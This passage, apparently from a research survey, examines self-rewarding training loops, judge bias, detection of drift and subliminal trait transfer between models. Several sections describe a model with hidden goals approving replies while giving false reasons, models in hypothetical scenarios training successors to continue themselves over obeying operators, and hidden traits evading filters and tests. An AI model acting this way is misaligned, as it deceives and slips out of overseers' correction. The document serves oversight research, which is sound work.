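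Successive models can agree with each other without being accurate, though. In the second round, they agreed on 92% of pairs under the rule, but their rankings matched the correct ones no more than 70% of the time. A bias that every version shares passes this consistency check, just as an answer that a model always gives wins a majority vote even if it is wrong.

How well the rule works also depends on the model's existing ability. With the weaker Llama 2, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.5% after two rounds, while plain self-rewarding lowered it to 40.1%. An outside reward model that also had access to the correct answers raised it to 59.4%.

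*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler reward, the log-probability that the model assigns to its own reply. In the basic version, each round squares the odds between any two replies if the fit is perfect. A 60–40 preference becomes about 69–31 after one round, 84–16 after two and 96–4 after three. This effect, called sharpening, helps only where the model already favours the better reply.

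Other fixes change what the model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the reward signals inside one model agree, but this does not correct any bias they share.

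### Is a second model an independent check?

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own text above text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own writing from that of people and other models with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference rose roughly in proportion to the ability.

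In ordinary self-rewarding, the same model writes all the candidate replies, so a judge's bias towards its own writing can't decide between them. This bias could matter more when a judge compares its own replies with those of an earlier version, as in the repair by Wang, Wang and colleagues. A judge that favours familiar text might also choose the most typical of its own replies, which would reduce variety over rounds of training.

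Replacing the judge with another model removes direct self-preference, but the new judge may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so this problem may grow as models improve.

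Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of harmful replies. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of harmful replies get past both. If the second judge misses 80% of those that the first one misses, 16% get past both, and the second judge adds very little. Its overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so people have to examine replies that the first judge wrongly approved to find out which case applies.

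The feedback model in Constitutional AI was not clearly independent of the chatbot, although Bai and colleagues describe it as independent. It came from the same series of language models and had presumably learned from much the same text.

A different judge can still help by judging better. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the larger version made different mistakes or just fewer of them.

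### The argument that AI feedback amplifies failures

The main worry about these methods is that a flaw in the first model will grow as later models train on its judgements. The argument has four premises:

1. The first model has some flaw in its conduct.
2. The same flaw affects its judgements.
3. Training on those judgements strengthens the flaw.
4. Nothing outside the loop corrects it.

If a model that tends to agree with mistaken users also judges agreement to be helpful, it will choose the more agreeable of two replies, and a successor trained on those choices will agree more often. The successor then judges the next round by the same standard or a worse one. Even a weak preference can come to dominate a model's outputs if it persists from round to round, as Ferbach and colleagues showed for curated images.

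It is hard to say whether a flaw in a model's behaviour also affects its judgements, and the answer differs from flaw to flaw. The chatbot that recommended a wifi-hacking app had learned to do as users asked, but it had also learned enough about harm to criticise its answer when prompted. Constitutional AI could use that criticism to improve the model. The same method would do much less for a model that mistook flattery for kindness, because its critiques would not identify the flattery as a fault.

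Training a model on its own judgements does not necessarily strengthen the flaws in them, because mistakes that point in different directions largely cancel out. Errors add up when they consistently point the same way, as with a bias towards flattery or length, which favours the same kind of reply to almost every request.

In Constitutional AI, people read the model's output and rewrote the principles when its replies became formulaic. This outside correction depends on people noticing the flaw, and a slight tendency to leave out inconvenient facts is harder to notice than stock phrases.

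Constitutional AI and the first rounds of self-rewarding did more good than harm in early experiments, which is evidence against the claim that AI feedback quickly makes models worse. The experiments are weaker evidence against slow amplification of errors, because they ran for only a few rounds and measured things that people or GPT-4 could judge. When Wang, He and colleagues ran self-rewarding for longer, a small early gain in accuracy turned into a large loss, though they did not measure conduct.

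A stronger version of the argument concerns a model that has long-term goals of its own and understands how its judgements will shape its successor. It could approve replies because they serve those goals, while giving other, acceptable reasons. The experiments above don't test this. Models could instead write critiques and leave the final judgement to people, which would cost more but give people a chance to disagree.

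### Do values last over many rounds?

Two studies from 2026 followed models through many more rounds. The loops above retrained a model's weights, but in these studies the models only rewrote prompts or answers, so their weights were the same at the end of a session.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov asked the model to improve itself in some runs, asked it to make itself happier in others, and gave it no goal in still others. Most of the 54 runs were limited to 20 versions, but one run with GPT-4o reached 101.

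For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs, usually from the first version. A search of 134 prompts from the runs without an assigned goal found no language about manipulation, domination or seeking power. But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped terms for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained.

Much of the stability probably comes from the unchanged weights, since the same model wrote every version in a run and would tend to return to the same values. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any loop, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than those of any other model.

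The prompts also show only what a model wrote about its values. To test whether the revisions improved its behaviour, Stroganov generated new answers with the prompts from before and after a revision. The same model, working from the older prompt, then chose between the answers without being told which prompt had produced each one. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

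| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each model had adopted all of these revisions as improvements. GPT-4o had described one as a "remarkable evolution", although it mostly replaced adjectives and section titles. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better. None of the 631 notes the models wrote on their own tests mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. The numbers in the table are small, and because each model was again judging itself, they would not reflect any flaw it failed to detect.

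*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, repeatedly revise answers on 189 tasks, with up to 20 cycles each. It combined changes in meaning, wording, format and statistical properties into a drift index, whose average stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44. This offers limited reassurance, because one of the stopping rules ended a task as soon as the index passed the limit. The index also rises when a model corrects a mistake, since the corrected answer differs from the original. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%.

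The results differed by type of task. Quality scores rose by 18.3% for programming and 16.8% for mathematics, and Sahoo and colleagues found no violations of the rules they had set, such as using valid syntax. On questions designed to test truthfulness, the score rose by only 3.8%, and they counted 170 violations. More than half were fabrications, and another 48 were cases of overconfidence.

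## How could an overseer tell that a loop is drifting?

An overseer can test the model before and after each round and list the problems it has started or stopped solving. But a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some problems will appear on the list even if training changed nothing.

### Gains that come from chance

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, both before and after training, and engineers give it 16 attempts each time. There is a 44% chance (0.95^16) that every attempt before training fails, and a 56% chance that at least one attempt after training succeeds. The problem therefore has a 25% chance (0.44 × 0.56) of looking newly solved, and the same chance of looking newly lost. More attempts only shift these false changes to harder problems. With 128 attempts, a problem the model solves 0.5% of the time also has a 25% chance of looking newly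 solved.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often an unchanged model appears to solve new problems. They tested Qwen3-8B twice without training it in between, with 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. It never solved 25 of the problems in the first test, but solved 7 of those 25 at least once in the second. That 28% rate is a measured null, the value a statistic takes when the model has not changed. By the same count, three runs of majority-vote training "newly solved" 17%, 19% and 36% of such problems, no more than some repeat tests of the untrained model did.

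Requiring two correct answers instead of one did not reliably fix the problem. It brought the null down to zero for that pair of tests, but the null averaged 5.8% over 110 such comparisons. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked whether the trained model's success rate on each problem had risen by more than chance could explain. They found no gains when they applied this method to the untrained model.

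They then used it to compare self-training with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers. The table covers the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most 5 times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Hard problems improved, per run | Change in accuracy on all 60 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, three runs | 8 to 11 | +13.0 to +15.8 |
| Own solutions with the true answer, one run | 2 | +1.8 |
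| Own solutions with the majority answer, three runs | 0 to 2 | −1.5 to +3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on majority votes, one run | 1 | +1.6 |

The second method used true answers to select solutions, so knowing which answers were right was not enough. The stronger model also contributed solutions that the smaller one hardly ever found. The evidence is weaker for problems that the untrained model had never solved. There were only ten, and distillation improved five while self-training improved two, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment covered only three rounds and one model, so it does not show that longer self-training would fail in the same way.

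The losses were larger than chance could explain. On 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, the model that trained on its own correct solutions could no longer reliably solve 106 that it had solved before, compared with about 8 for an untrained model. The trained model's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points.

Measurement can also make a good method look harmful. In one comparison, distillation seemed to destroy more abilities than any other method, but the student had picked up its teacher's wordy style. The share of its answers that hit the length limit had risen from 16.5% to 65.3%.

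### Why the loop's own score can rise

A score that the loop computes for itself measures how well answers meet the loop's own standard, and training pushes the model towards that standard. Suppose a judge detects most calculation errors but few unjustified assumptions. The numbers below are invented.

| Answers out of 100 | Before training | After training | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
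| Correct | 70 | 60 | 100% |
| Calculation slip | 20 | 5 | 10% |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 35 | 90% |
| Accepted by the judge | 81 | 92 | |

The judge's score rises by 11 points while accuracy falls by 10, because training has replaced errors the judge detects with errors it misses. An outside judge without self-preference could still accept the same assumptions.

Xu and colleagues saw an even more misleading signal in one of their reinforcement-learning runs. Between two rounds, the majority vote became more unanimous, and its accuracy on the training questions rose from 77.9% to 85.1%. Over the same period, the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, as the model began repeating itself endlessly. Even checking the votes against true answers would not have revealed the problem.

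### How many trusted labels it takes

An overseer can test the model on a held-out set of questions with trusted answers that never enter training. This can reveal a fall in accuracy that the loop's own score hides, or show that the model's most confident answers have become less reliable even when overall accuracy is steady. It can't reveal changes on kinds of question that the set leaves out, and nobody can build such a set for work that people can't judge. The set also stops being independent if engineers keep using it to choose which version of the model to continue from.

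The size of the set determines how small a fall it can detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × V / (fall in accuracy)²

V is the variance that each question contributes to the comparison. If accuracy falls from 80% to 78% and each test uses different questions, V is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.33. Each test then needs about 6,500 questions.

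Using the same questions both times removes variation from some questions being harder than others. V then depends mainly on how many answers change. If 6% go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, V is about 0.10 and 1,950 questions are enough.

| Fall from 80% | Different questions, per test | Same questions, 10% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 1,950 |
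| 5 points | 1,090 | 310 |

Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 170 problems, which were enough to find the peak before a collapse. By this calculation, a set of that size would reliably detect only a fall of about 7 points or more, even if every test used the same questions.

Slow drift is harder to catch. If accuracy falls by half a point per round, detecting the change from one round to the next takes about 31,000 questions. Comparing each version with the starting model takes far fewer, because the gap grows to 2 points after four rounds. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

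Small tests of behavior have the same problem. When Xu and colleagues tested a model with 10 harmful requests, self-training appeared to make it 10 percentage points less likely to refuse. The effect disappeared when they used 50 requests. Later repeats gave conflicting results, and the team could conclude only that any change was probably smaller than about 11 points.

### Early signs

Because trusted labels are expensive, researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require them. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) proposes watching the entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. In five runs with a small model trained on a growing share of children's stories it had generated itself, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of round 4. Perplexity on real stories passed five times its lowest value in round 6.

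The two-round warning depends partly on those thresholds, since entropy only had to halve while perplexity had to increase fivefold. Zhang also ran the loop with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, once without real data in the later rounds and once with 10% real data.

| Round | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
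| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

An alarm set at half the starting entropy would have gone off in round 4 of the run without real data, when perplexity had already more than doubled from its lowest point. In the run with real data, it would have gone off in round 2, although that run never collapsed. Entropy in the run without real data did start falling while perplexity was still improving, but in round 2 it was higher than in the run with real data.

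An early warning would be useful because late repairs work less well. In one run on the stories, a small amount of real data brought perplexity down to 57 when Zhang added it in round 4, but only to 124 in round 8. Zhang also tried automatically reducing the amount of generated text as entropy fell. This prevented collapse and ended with a perplexity of 11.9. Using a constant 27% of generated text, the automatic method's average, did slightly better at 10.9. Using less generated text clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that adjusting the amount as entropy fell did.

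Loss of rare cases is a more direct sign of the damage, but detecting it takes a lot of output. If one image in 1,000 should show a bittern, an overseer needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The overseer also has to know in advance which rare cases to count. In Zhang's test on photographs, the loss of rarely predicted classes often appeared after the fall in entropy.

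A warning method is useful only if it stays silent when nothing is wrong, since an alarm that always sounds will catch every collapse. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) therefore compared warning methods at similar false-alarm rates, between 3% and 7%. The tests used stock-market crises and a simulated film recommender whose suggestions were repeatedly fed back into it.

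None of the methods met the standard. On the film data, the closest of 105 settings gave false alarms in 1.4% of healthy cases and caught 11% of the failures. Mullett's own detector, which looked for growing disturbances, persistent patterns and shrinking diversity, raised no alarms in 40,339 cases. On average, all three signs differed between healthy and failing cases in the expected direction, but the differences were too small to tell the two apart.

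The standard was strict, because a method also failed if it gave too few false alarms. With only 38 healthy periods in the market test, a method had to give exactly two to pass. Mullett left the equivalent test for later work, so the result doesn't rule out a useful signal in language models. But Zhang's experiments don't provide a false-alarm rate either, and the run with 10% real data suggests that the rate could be high.

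### A preference hidden in numbers

All of these checks look for changes in what a model produces. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it, an effect they named subliminal learning. The main experiment works as follows:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
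4. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original work also found that traits could pass through code and written reasoning. Misaligned behaviour can pass to a student in the same way. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, it appeared at first for only a few animals.

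Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the student starts with parameters θ and the teacher has parameters θ + δ, where δ is a small change that produces the trait. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the outputs for some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss, moves the student by η JᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

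δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the guarantee no longer holds. An overseer also can't use the theorem to predict how strongly a given trait will show up in behaviour.

### When the effect appears

Experiments on whether teacher and student must share a starting point have given mixed results. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer through numbers from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for any of three animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, the student developed a stronger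 preference than any comparison model in 97% of training runs, and the typical increase among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the typical increase was 0.8 points.

That advantage disappeared in another of their experiments, where the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied its own probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. A teacher's scores can therefore transmit a trait even if the teacher writes nothing, but these scores contain far more detail than a judgment of which of two replies is better.

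The training method matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tied the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. In its experiments, the effect vanished when the whole model was trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this account by tuning the learning rate separately for each add-on size. With about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. Full training could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point strengthened the transfer, although engineers might expect them to prevent it.

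Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend heavily on the system prompt. One student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13.0% when tested with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. An overseer who tests a model without the system prompt used in training could therefore miss the trait almost entirely.

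Most of this work concerns favourite animals, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, a tendency to hack in a simulated environment, and better letter counting. These results depended on the exact set-up.

### Does a hidden trait grow over rounds?

Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten rounds. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model trained only on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, its first student in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The preference weakened but persisted, although the researchers had picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

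The tenth-round students still had a preference for owls that testing their answers didn't bring out. Without the usual system prompt, they never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers' on every prompt. Adding the students' shift to the original model's activity made that model mention owls in 19% of its answers under the same conditions.

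In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar chains with ordinary text that openly displayed a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism. The traits mostly faded or stayed level. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained models on generated documents, usually as the writing became less coherent.

Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model and used direct preference optimisation to favour that model's replies over the original model's. They mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original. The repair to self-rewarding by Wang, Wang and colleagues also pairs new replies with the original model's, so it may amplify traits too.

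### What a filter can miss

Because of subliminal learning, text can still transmit a trait after a filter has removed every mention of it. This can happen in prose as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found that preferences could pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences despite strict filtering, and the effect was strong for two of five traits.

A model can transmit a bias by choosing among texts it did not write. Feng and colleagues describe a method that filters existing pairs of replies, keeping those where telling the model something like "you love owls" would most increase its preference for the better-rated reply. A student model trained on the selected pairs can acquire the preference for owls. Loops that use a model as their verifier also let it select the training data, though nobody has shown that ordinary quality filtering has the same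 effect.

An overseer therefore needs to know which model produced or selected the data, and to test that model as well as the data. An overseer can also use a model to look for a trait in the data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they recovered named the right animal. The search works best when the teacher got its trait from a prompt and the overseer has the model that the teacher came from.

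In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait in the student's parameters instead. They train copies of one model on several data sets, which come from the same teacher but cover different tasks. The tasks need different skills, so the copies' parameters change by different amounts in most directions, but a trait should change them by about the same amount in every copy. Their estimate divides the average change across copies by its variance. A skill that changes the parameters by 10 on average, with a variance of 25, scores 0.4, while a trait that changes them by only 1, with a variance of 0.01, scores 100.

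This method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for. But it always returns some direction, so someone still has to amplify that direction in the model and see what changes. It can also miss a trait that the tasks require. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that needs only one trained model and identified the trait in nearly every student tested. These results don't yet show that an overseer could find a subtle fault of judgement in a large model.

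### When a model shapes its successor

In these experiments, the teacher could not choose what its student became. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) examined what models would do if they could. Hao and Ho first trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, the answer was the model's weights, the process currently running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues described what would count as the same self but expressed no wish to preserve it.

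In one scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and could train it to be a continuation of the old model, to obey the operator, or to put the old model's instructions first. In another, the successor's training data contained six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of the self, and the model could leave the groups unchanged or raise one to half of the data. The figures are averages over the five models.

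| What "I" refers to | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the operator | Model favours its own idea of the self |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 96% | – |
| Weights | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 41% | 67% |

Models were much more likely to choose continuation when their idea of the self let a successor count as the same self. This tendency did not come entirely from the added training. When Hao and Ho asked models without that training whether a successor should keep their preferences, the models chose to keep them 98% of the time.

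An overseer who read the favoured examples one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them. The change would show up in the proportions, with one group growing from a sixth of the data to half. In a real loop, the overseer would need a record of the mixture before the model changed it and a way to sort the examples into groups.

The study measured which labelled options models chose in imaginary situations. The models had no tools and no control over actual training, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.
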